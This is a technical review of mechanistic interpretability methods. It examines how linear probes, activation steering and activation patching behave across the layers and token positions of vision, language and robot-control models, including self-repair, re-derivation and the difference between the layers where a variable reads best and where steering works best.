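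A ring does not show that the model uses a continuous angle, either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved around the weekday ring at layer 2 of the same model. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Joseph and colleagues used only eight directions, so their ring could also consist of separate states. A model may not even calculate with its ring. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but works out "six months after August" with the features it uses for ordinary base-10 addition.

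### Steering with one probe or many

To count the dimensions that carry motion direction, Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe for sin θ and cos θ, removed the two dimensions it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until the probes failed. Motion direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the transition.

They then steered clips at layer 8 toward 90 degrees. For each clip, they changed the activation only within the chosen probes' dimensions, so that all those probes gave 90 degrees. The average error stayed above 80 degrees with one probe but fell below 0.5 degrees with all of them.

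The circular code can't explain why one probe was not enough. Each probe covers both a sine and a cosine, so even the smallest edit controls a whole plane and can set any angle in it. The more likely reason is redundancy. Suppose an activation holds 20 equally strong copies of the angle and the reader averages them. For a clip at 0 degrees, changing some of the copies to 90 gives:

| Copies changed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
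|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle read | 0° | 3° | 18° | 45° | 72° | 90° |

An error below 0.5 degrees is weaker evidence if the probes used to make the edit also measured the error, because the edit is calculated to satisfy them. A fairer test used steering probes trained on 240 clips and a separate evaluation probe trained on the other 103. The evaluation probe's output differed from the target direction by 82.9 degrees without steering, by more than 50 degrees with one to five steering probes, and by 11.9 degrees with 20. On unedited clips, its output differed from the true direction by 4.9 degrees. The edit therefore changed information that a separately trained probe could also decode.

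A successful edit may need only one vector, even when information about motion is spread over dozens of dimensions. Let μ_right and μ_up be the average activations for clips moving right and up. A linear probe with weights w and bias b has an average output of w·μ_right + b on rightward clips. Adding the vector μ_up − μ_right to their activations changes this to w·μ_up + b, the probe's average for upward clips. This works however many dimensions carry the motion direction, because the vector changes all of them at once.

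A probe's weights usually don't point in the direction the activation moves when the variable changes. For example, if an activation is (y + n, n), where n is noise unrelated to y, the best probe for y subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing y changes only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves y + 2n, from which a second probe can still partly read y. Counting successive probes therefore gives two dimensions, although y affects only one.

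The failure with one probe is therefore evidence only about edits along probe weights. Steering with the difference between the average activations for each pair of motion directions would test whether other single vectors also fail, though each starting direction would still need its own vector. The information is also spread over many dimensions before the transition. With a looser stopping rule, Joseph and colleagues counted 114 dimensions for motion direction at layer 3, 78 at layer 7 and 136 at layer 8.

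None of these tests measured the model's behaviour. The evaluation probe read layer 8, the same layer that the researchers had edited, so the results show only that an edit there can make a linear probe read a new motion direction. They don't show whether the model uses that direction in later layers.

### Turning the ball in a generated video

A model that generates video allows a more direct test, because we can see whether the ball changes course. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* on three such models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which start from noise and remove it in steps. They chose 52 random seeds for which the ball rolled left and steered it to the right at one layer during the first quarter of the steps.

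One vector added to every token did not work. Weak pushes had no effect, and stronger ones ruined the video before the ball turned. A separate vector for each token, taken from a probe trained on all the tokens without averaging, did make the ball roll right:

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vector for each token | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asking for rightward motion | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
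| Same vectors, reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pushes also did some damage. With the reversed vectors, which should have kept the ball rolling left, the tracking software detected leftward motion in 77% of the Wan videos but only 33% of the Open-Sora ones. But none of the reversed pushes sent the ball right, so the rightward turns depended on the direction of the push and were not just a side effect of damage.

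Unlike the layer-8 test, this result is evidence that later computation responds to the edited activations. The single vector also failed for a different reason. Kneifl and colleagues point out that the ball occupies only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens kept only about 3% of the steering signal and steered the background as strongly as the ball. In all three models, probes could read physical quantities such as speed and direction from the first few layers onward, so the single vector's failure does not mean the information was missing.

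## Information that moves between token positions

Turning the ball in a generated video worked only when each token got its own vector, because few of the tokens carried the signal. The tokens that carry a variable also change with depth, because attention copies information between positions. A success curve for one position can jump because the information has just arrived there, or drop because later layers no longer read it there, even if the model as a whole has gained no new information.

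### Counting in a vision transformer

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) show both effects in one small model. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 32-pixel patches, to count black shapes. Each shape was a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. The classification head output a count from 1 to 10, and after training the model got every test image right.

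In their main example, the clean image contains one square and one rectangle, so the answer is 2. The corrupted image lacks the rectangle, so the answer is 1. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time, and recorded the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". They ran six experiments:

1. Copy the rectangle's tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run.
2. Copy the empty tokens at the same place from the corrupted run into the clean run.
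3. Copy the square's token from the clean run into the corrupted run.
4. Copy the square's token from the corrupted run into the clean run.
5. Copy the CLS token from the clean run into the corrupted run.
6. Copy the CLS token from the corrupted run into the clean run.

As with the Paris and Rome prompts, the experiment's design determines the values at both ends of every curve, because the two runs initially differ only at the rectangle's position and the classification head uses only the CLS token.

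| Tokens copied | Before the first layer | After the last layer | Where the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's place (1 and 2) | must flip the answer | no effect possible | early layers |
| Square (3 and 4) | no effect possible | no effect possible | middle layers |
| CLS (5 and 6) | no effect possible | must flip the answer | last layers |

The result for the square is the most informative, because the design does not guarantee that copying its token will change the answer at any layer. Both images contain the same square in the same place, so its token can differ between the runs only through what attention has brought in from the rest of the picture. In the middle layers, copying this one token changed the answer from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1 in the other direction. By then, information about the count had reached the tokens of other objects, and later layers were using it.

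Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, and the probes nearly reverse the picture:

| | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object token, probe | weak | above 90% |
| Object token, patch | flips the answer | no effect |
| CLS, probe | above 90% | above 90% |
| CLS, patch | no effect | flips the answer |

A probe on CLS finds the count several layers before the late jump in patching success, so the jump can't mark the point where CLS first contains the count. Someone who patched only CLS would miss this and conclude that the model first knows the count in its last layers.

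Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing the count from the object tokens into CLS. A copied CLS vector would then have little effect, because the following layers keep adding the count from the current image. They suggest that this transfer stops in the last layers. The output would then depend on CLS, and the count could still be read from the object tokens but would no longer affect the output. They call this explanation preliminary. Blocking attention from CLS to the object tokens, layer by layer, would test it directly.

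The contents of the middle-layer object tokens are less clear. In one test, the original image had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the four-object run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), and copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Adding a second square never produced 4. Huang and Chang conclude that these tokens hold only an inaccurate count, which agrees with the weak probe results. But all the other tokens, including the background, came from the one-object run and may have lowered the answer. Copying every patch token at once would show which explanation is right. The probes may also have had too little data, since the training split contained only about 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers.

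These results come from one model and from artificial shapes that line up exactly with the patch grid. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images in total and report the same pattern throughout.

### Success that falls with depth

If information leaves a token, or if later layers have already collected it, edits to that token should work at early layers and fail at late ones. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, found this pattern in π0.5, the robot-control model in which Bhardwaj and colleagues had looked for task progress. They gave a simulated robot an instruction, such as to fetch the bowl on the stove, and replaced the goal word's activations at one layer with those from a run whose instruction named the wooden cabinet. An edit succeeded if the robot completed the task from the other run.

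The choice of scenes matters here, because π0.5 often ignores its instructions. With no instruction at all, it still succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes in one set of tasks. Perales Valdes and Garg therefore used only scenes where it succeeded at most 3 times in 10 without one. In both scenes where the goal was a location, editing the goal word at layer 0 or layer 5 redirected the robot in 10 out of 10 attempts. The table gives the last layer at which edits remained effective:

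| Tokens edited | Goal is a location | Goal is an object |
|---|---|---|
| Goal word | layer 6 | layer 2 |
| Instruction and camera tokens | layer 13 | layer 13 |

Editing the whole instruction worked over about the same range of layers as editing only the goal word. Editing the camera tokens as well worked over a much wider range, so the model must have passed information about the goal to them in the early layers. That a goal-word edit fails at layer 8 therefore does not mean that the robot's goal is already settled.

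Perales Valdes and Garg also held the goal-word edit in place from the chosen layer to the end of the language backbone, and success still dropped at nearly the same depth. The later layers were probably no longer using that word. If they had been restoring the old goal there, holding the edit should have helped.

Even the widest edit fails after layer 13 because π0.5 produces the robot's movements with a separate network, the action expert, that takes information from every layer of the backbone. An edit made after layer 13 can reach the action expert only through the last four of the 18 layers, and the information from earlier layers still describes the old goal. An edit after the final layer can't reach the action expert at all.

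Image tokens in models that answer in words show a similar decline. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered the image tokens of LLaVA-Next from one kind of object toward another, for example to make the model describe hay bales as pizza. Steering worked best in early layers. Setting all image tokens to zero at a single early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect. Linear probes could still read the kind of object from the image tokens throughout the model, so deep image tokens resemble the last-layer object tokens in the counting model.

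The zeroing result is weaker than it looks because Rajaram and colleagues scored only how coherent the descriptions were, so a fluent description of the wrong object would pass. The decline in steering is better evidence because for steering they also scored whether the text described the target object. *VisiPruner* (2025) measured accuracy and found that discarding all image tokens from layer 26 onward lowered a model's score on GQA, a set of questions about pictures, only from 61.95 to 61.91.

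The depth at which image tokens stop mattering depends on both the model and the output it has to produce. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) blocked information flow from image tokens to text tokens in windows of five layers. Performance fell most when the window was around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision, and did not fall when it was at either end of the network. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that models could still give one-token answers when the image tokens were removed early, but needed those tokens in deeper layers to produce longer outputs.

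### Late jumps at the last word

Researchers usually patch language models at the last position of the prompt, so most of the curves start flat. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for facts such as the capital of France while forbidding it to use the word "Paris". For 250 prompts, Rana copied the vector at the last position from a run without the ban into the run with the ban and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed.

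At layers 0 to 17, the change was always below 0.01. On prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, it stayed below 0.1 until layer 25, then reached 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer. The small early changes don't rule out the ban playing a part before layer 18, because its words are still in the prompt and, as Rana points out, later layers can read them from the positions where they appear.

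A patch at the last layer always reproduces the other run's prediction, so the height of the curve there is not a finding either. The 0.38 is the amount by which the ban had lowered the probability. On prompts where the model broke the ban, the same patches lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so pooling the two groups would have partly cancelled the effect. Rana reran the study after discovering, among other errors, that the original patching code had reused activations altered by earlier patches.

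Information can also be readable at one position while edits work best at another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that, for multiple-choice questions, a probe could decode the winning option at the end of the option list. Patching there along the probe's directions had a negligible effect on the answer, but the effect rose sharply at the final token before the answer.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found the same for arithmetic in Gemma4-12B, a 48-layer model that solves problems given as text or as images of text. With text, linear probes could read the result at several positions before the end of the prompt, but edits had the strongest effect at the last position. For these edits, they learned 22 directions at layer 43. Replacing the activation's components along these directions with those from another problem made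 the model write that problem's answer in roughly 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image.

Some of these edits took effect one token later. The model writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time, and Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into 9 that the output matrix uses to choose the current digit and 13 that don't affect its output. They then put one number into the 9 directions and another with the same first digit into the other 13, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but the complete answer matched the number in the 13 directions in 69.2% of cases. With an unrelated number there instead, the figure was 8.9%. The model must have read the edited state through attention when it wrote the second digit. A steering or patching curve scored only on the first digit would have shown almost no effect.

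### Arriving at a position or being computed there

A jump at the last position can also come from computation done there, and we can't tell this apart from information arriving from earlier positions by looking at the curve for the answer. Arithmetic in Llama models involves both.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and tested how many layers the tokens could go through without exchanging information. They replaced each token's activation with its average over many sums that contained the same token but different other numbers. This keeps general information about the token and removes information about the rest of the sum. The model still answered well when they did this for layers 0 to 14, but its accuracy collapsed when they included layer 15. When only the last token could attend to the others, and only at layers 15 and 16, the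 model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right.

So two layers of transfer are enough for these sums, and the last position can do the rest of the computation by itself. The experiment does not show that the unaltered model transfers no information before layer 15, since a network may transfer information earlier than the task requires.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* separates the two steps in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?". For each layer, the researchers learned a small set of directions at the last token for each quantity and patched only those. The "six" became editable at layer 15, but the answer became editable only after layer 18. At that point, success in editing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The jump at layer 15 shows the "six" reaching the last token. The jump at layer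 18 most likely marks the addition, because the inputs stop being useful just as the result appears. A curve for the answer alone would fit equally well with a sum computed at another token position and moved to the last token at layer 18.

What arrives may also be something other than the answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star, for example. They patched between runs with different pictures and different questions, and arranged the letters so that each kind of transferred information would produce a different answer. At the colon just before the answer, the patches had three successive effects:

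- Up to layer 20, copying the vector left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases.
- At layers 23 to 29, the model tended to give the letter from its own picture, but from the panel that was correct in the other run. The vector carried a location, which later layers used to look up a letter.
- From layer 30, the model gave the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases.

The onset is therefore around layer 23 or at layer 30, depending on which answer counts as a success. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) reported a similar sequence in Pythia-2.8B, a text-only model. Patches before layer 13 did nothing, patches in the middle layers transferred the question, and patches after layer 27 transferred the finished answer.

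Gandikota and colleagues also traced the location back to the word for the shape, where patching around layer 20 transferred it in at most 36.1% of cases. At the tokens between that word and the colon, no single-token patch changed the answer at any layer. Part of the information was spread over several of these tokens, so editing one position at a time would miss it. Sixteen attention heads bring the location to the colon. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads.

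### Patching one position, all positions or a range of layers

In an ordinary transformer, patching every position at a layer removes the jump whatever its cause, because a complete copy of the activations recreates the other run from that layer on. The test therefore can't show whether the jump is only a matter of position. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls all-position patching uninformative and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

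Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, come close to running the full comparison. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya computes its score at a marker token placed in front. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, and a fine-tuned version of Laya then followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of questions. They copied activations from runs with the original names and measured recovery, here of the right option's lead over the others. These are the results on two of their four types of question:

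| Tokens copied | Layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The markers show a clear jump at layer 16, which almost vanishes when the patch includes the names. The early values in the last row are probably below 1 because only 86% of the names had the same number of tokens in both runs, and Khan and colleagues could not copy the rest.

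However, the flat row can't show that movement caused the jump, because it would be just as flat if the model had computed something new at the markers in layer 16. Better evidence for movement is that the names lose their influence at the same layer where the markers gain theirs. Khan and colleagues also blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. The model then followed the misplaced name on only 16.2% of questions, while its accuracy with the original names hardly changed (90.0%, down from 90.3%). Blocking attention from the markers to the question or the text made almost no difference. Probes could read the name at the markers from layer 0, so even here the jump does not mark when the name first appears at that position.

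A successful patch at one position shows that changing that vector alone is enough to change the answer. A failed patch shows much less, because the information may be at another token or spread across several. Blocking experiments require the same caution. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information also goes to the tokens that mark the speaker's role, so cutting off only the final token does not stop it. If patches at an early position stop working at later layers, the curve shows the last layer at which that position still mattered, but not when the transfer began or which attention heads carried it out. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) notes this limit for residual-stream patching.

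Patching all positions is mainly useful as a check on the code, as in the study of noisy maths problems by Labiosa and colleagues. The check works only if the patch covers the whole state, which in π0.5 would have to include the action expert. Unlike a full patch, adding the same steering vector to every token doesn't recreate another run, so a steering curve can still jump when the researcher edits all positions, though the choice of position can't explain that jump.

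Some researchers hold a patch in place over a range of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) copies activations at a layer and all later layers, so that later layers can't suppress a short-lived signal. At the last position, this would succeed from any starting layer, because the patch includes the final vector. The method is more useful at earlier positions, where it tests whether any layer after the starting one still reads those tokens. If a held patch works where a single-layer patch failed, later layers were probably overwriting the edit. If both fail, as they did for π0.5's goal words in deeper layers, the network has probably already copied the relevant information from those tokens.

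## Edits that are undone and edits that come too late

Some edits that fail at one layer succeed when repeated over several layers, unlike the edits to π0.5's goal word. This suggests that later layers undo the single edit. In that case, a failure at an early layer shows only that the edit did not last, and the layer may well have held the information. An edit near the output may instead fail because too few layers remain for it to take effect.

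### How an edit can disappear

An added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds roughly its opposite, but its effect can also vanish in other ways. Activation norms tend to grow with depth, so the vector may become a small part of the total. Attention may bring the original value back from tokens the researcher did not edit. Later layers may also store the variable along a different direction, in which case the old vector is still there but later layers no longer use it.

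To measure the survival of an edit made at layer l, researchers usually train a probe at each later layer t and compare how far the predictions move:

survival(l → t) = (change in the probe's prediction at layer t) / (change in the probe's prediction at layer l)

Work on compensation inside language models began with removals. In 2023, several groups switched off parts of a model and found that the output changed less than expected, because later components partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this self-repair on ordinary text, one attention head at a time. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later responds, replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text should lower the logit by about that amount. They therefore define

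self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

Perhaps 30% of the recovery came from the final normalisation. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. Another part came from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote, and cancel less when a component is removed. Such neurons might also cancel part of an added vector, but Rushing and Nanda removed outputs and did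 not test steering. Recovery can happen across tokens as well as layers. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models sometimes correct themselves partway through a steered answer, which weakens the effect of steering without removing it.

### Edits to distance in a vision transformer

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, measured how much of an edit survives in later layers of ViT-B/16, a 12-layer image classifier. The edited variable was the distance from the camera to whatever each patch of a photo shows. Linear probes predicted this distance best at layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 metres. For 20 pairs of photos with very different distances, Sanghavi replaced one photo's component along the probe's direction with the other's and left the other 767 dimensions unchanged. The table gives the share of the shift that probes at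 later layers still detected.

| Layer edited | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

Sanghavi concludes that the network partly re-derives distance at every layer instead of just passing it on, and that its middle layers code distance in a more stable way than its early ones. But every layer has its own probe, so these numbers could fall even if no layer responded to the edit. Suppose the edit adds c·u, where u is a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction at layer l. If the vector passes through unchanged, the prediction of the probe at layer t, which has weights w_t, changes by

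c·(w_t · u)

If the probes at layers 1 and 2 point in nearly perpendicular directions, the second probe barely registers the edit, even though the edit is fully intact. The probe weights alone are enough to calculate the score each probe would give if no layer changed the edit. Only a score below that value would be evidence that later layers undid some or all of the edit.

The result for layer 1 is also weak because the early probes were hardly reading distance. At the embeddings, the probe's error was 1.13 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for a probe on an untrained network. Sanghavi thinks the probe on the untrained network relies on position, since the bottom of an indoor photo is usually closer to the camera. An edit at layer 1 may have changed simple cues like this. Sanghavi did not test whether any of the edits changed the classifier's labels.

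### Editing one layer or several

*Stories in Space* had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a short story was, and used the weights of linear probes as steering vectors. After an edit at layer 8, probes detected more happiness for a few layers, but the increase then disappeared. Adding vectors at every layer from 7 to 14 made the change last through to the output. The paper attributes the difference to self-repair.

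Repeating the edit would also help even if the model were not undoing it. The model gets eight pushes instead of one, the last is six layers closer to the output, and each follows the direction that the probe uses at that layer. To narrow down the cause, one could test a single push at layer 8 that is eight times as strong and, separately, a single push of ordinary strength at layer 14.

In the same study, difference-of-means vectors did work at a single layer, so the model has no general defence against edits to emotion. The choice of vector must matter too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this with a family of directions:

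w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_1 − μ_0)

Here μ_1 and μ_0 are the average activations with and without a property, I is the identity matrix, and Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. A very large λ gives the difference of means. A small λ gives more weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary little, which usually makes a better probe. Sadeghi and Becker scaled the vectors so that they all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three language models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. So when a probe's weights fail as a steering vector, the cause may be the choice of direction rather than the layer.

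Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested more directly how long an edit has to last. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts with ten examples of a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They also built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads on unshuffled prompts. Adding this vector at one early layer could restore the right behaviour. They then subtracted it at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the edit into something that no longer depended on the vector, some of the effect should have remained.

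In all 14 cases that Shih and colleagues carried forward, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. In both models, the vector had to stay in the stream until past the middle of the network, so later layers can't have cancelled it quickly. However, in the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts.

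Edits of a natural size had almost no effect. Shrinking the vector to the length of that difference, or copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt at that layer alone, gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying it at that layer and every later one. The comparison favours the repeated copy, which includes the last layer and so necessarily reproduces the correct run's prediction for the next token. Still, the single copy's failure is consistent with re-derivation, because later layers can reread the shuffled examples in the prompt. It is equally consistent with information about the task not yet having reached the final token at layer 7 or 8.

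### A value that lasts from layer 39

Re-derivation is also the preferred explanation of Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, for a sharper pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 64 layers. Each prompt contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, a short passage, and the question of which letter belongs to the passage's language. Mazaheri copied the activation at the end of the prompt from a run with a passage in another language. The Jacobian lens then showed how far the copied language had risen in the ranking of the vocabulary at layers 46 to 51:

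| Layer patched | 33 | 36 | 39 | 42 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the copied language | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

The effect remaining after a patch at layer 33 is indistinguishable from zero. About half of the full effect remains after a patch at layer 36, and practically all of it remains after a patch at layer 39 or later.

The model's answers changed at similar depths. Each prompt has its own table, so a model that looks up the copied language in the current table should choose one particular wrong letter. Mazaheri patched the last few tokens and compared how often the model chose that letter with how often it chose each of the other wrong letters. The rates did not differ up to layer 33. The model chose the predicted letter more often by 7 to 11 percentage points at layer 36 and by 30 to 40 points at layer 39, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts.

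Mazaheri attributes this to attention. The passage is unedited, so the layers after an early patch can read the original language from it again and replace the copied one. The levelling off at layer 39 gives this explanation some support, because if every layer weakened the edit by a fixed fraction, a patch at layer 45 should survive clearly better than one at layer 39. But the table appears to use a percentile scale, on which the first- and twenty-fifth-ranked tokens in the vocabulary differ by only 0.0001, so the scale's ceiling could hide differences among the later patches.

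A proper test of re-derivation would hide the passage from the layers above an early patch. If those layers were re-deriving the language from the passage, the value patched at layer 33 should persist. Mazaheri did not run this test. A weaker one, which replaced only the last twelve tokens of the passage, had no useful effect, and Mazaheri calls it uninformative because the language can still be identified from the rest of the passage. The patched value could therefore also have disappeared because later layers overwrote it for other reasons, normalisation shrank it, or the copied vector was incompatible with the activations around it.

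There may also have been little to copy at layer 33 because the language had not yet arrived in a readable form, in which case there was no edit to undo. Reading at a fixed late layer can't distinguish a value that faded from one that the patch never installed, so Mazaheri also ran a sweep that read the language only three to five layers above each patch. Patches at layers 24 to 33 still produced no measurable rise. In the same sweep, attention at layer 39 brought in most of the language that the lens could read at the end of the prompt.

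### Edits with too few layers left

Patches far above layer 39 have a different problem, which is that they often change the answer to a wrong letter other than the predicted one. Mazaheri's figures imply that after a patch at layer 39, the model chose the predicted letter in about 39% of cases and each of the two other wrong letters in about 3%. From layer 48 on, the model gave its original answer only about 19% of the time, but the predicted letter's share was still roughly 40%, while the other two had risen to roughly 20% each. By that depth, the copied state probably held the other run's finished answer, and too few layers were left to look up a language in the current table.

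Patching the whole vector after the last layer always transfers the other run's prediction, as it did for CLS in the counting model, but adding a steering vector there works only if the vector already points toward the right tokens. Shih and colleagues added their vectors after the final layer and found effects of −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama, compared with 0.54 and 0.82 at the usual early layer. They treat this result as supplementary because another part of the same experiment missed a numerical tolerance. It still fits the subtraction test, since the vector has to remain until late in the network but some layers still have to process it.

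Fading and lateness together can shape a whole curve. Suppose a model has 24 layers and a variable is equally readable at all of them. Each layer after an edit preserves 80% of it, and each also converts 30% of whatever has not yet taken a form that affects the output. With n layers left, the effect is

effect = 0.8ⁿ × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

| Layer edited | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
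| Effect | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the onset is at layer 14. The curve peaks at layer 21 and then collapses, although nothing about the variable changes at any of these layers.

### Reading and steering peaks in three omni-modal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar product to explain real steering curves. They studied emotion in three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. Their 375 samples covered anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness in all three media. To measure reading, they trained linear probes on audio or images and tested them on text. To steer, they took the difference between the average activations on emotional and neutral samples and removed the two directions along which the data varied most.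 They set the vector's length to 12% of the activation's length at every layer. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the model's replies.

| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | layer 27 | layer 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | layer 25 | layer 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | layer 10 | layer 19 | 0.36 |

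Wang and colleagues conclude that reading and intervention work at different layers, and that it is a mistake to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy. The warning is justified for Qwen2.5-Omni, since the probe did best at the last layer.

The distance between the peaks exaggerates the separation, though. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering worked best at layer 20, and the emotion probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by that layer. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart as a dissociation. All three models met only the second criterion. The probing and steering curves also come from different directions in the activations, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that this can matter even at a single layer.

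The paper's most striking figure is a 26-fold gap in steering strength, from a test of joy in Qwen2.5-Omni with 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold gap comes from comparing four injections with one. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about seven, which Wang and colleagues also report. Even this ratio is unreliable, because it divides by the effect at layer 27, which could be zero. If the true effect there were 0.1, which is inside its interval, layer 18 would be only one and a half times as effective.

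A larger sweep gives better evidence that late steering is weak. It covered all 28 layers with 20 prompts and five random seeds each. Joy rose by 0.194 at layer 18, while effects at layers 25 to 27 were close to zero. The other emotions responded much less, with peaks of 0.079 for anger and 0.040 for sadness. In GPT-5.5's ratings of replies steered at four layers, joy rose by 0.246 and the other two by only about 0.02 each. The late decline is therefore fairly well established for joy in this model but uncertain for anger and sadness.

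Wang and colleagues explain the decline with the logit lens, which showed that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 tokens at layer 23. They argue that steering works while the emotion is encoded but the model has not yet committed to a word, and that later edits can no longer change the word. But an edit can change the prediction at any layer if it is strong enough and points toward the right tokens. It is more likely that the vector from layer 27 does not point toward words that would make a reply joyful, and that no layers remain to convert it into one that does. Multiplying the vector by the output matrix would show which words it favours.

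Steering can also weaken with depth because the model stops reading the edited tokens, as Rajaram and colleagues proposed for image tokens. That explanation is unlikely here because Wang and colleagues steered every token the model generated.

### Testing the product of readability and remaining depth

Wang and colleagues combine the two requirements in a formula:

steering(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

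Here probe(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and L is the number of the last layer. Steering needs an accuracy above θ and more than τ remaining layers, and it improves with both. They searched for the best values of θ and τ separately in each model:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | layer 20 | layer 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | layer 16 | layer 15 |
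| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | layer 10 | layer 19 |

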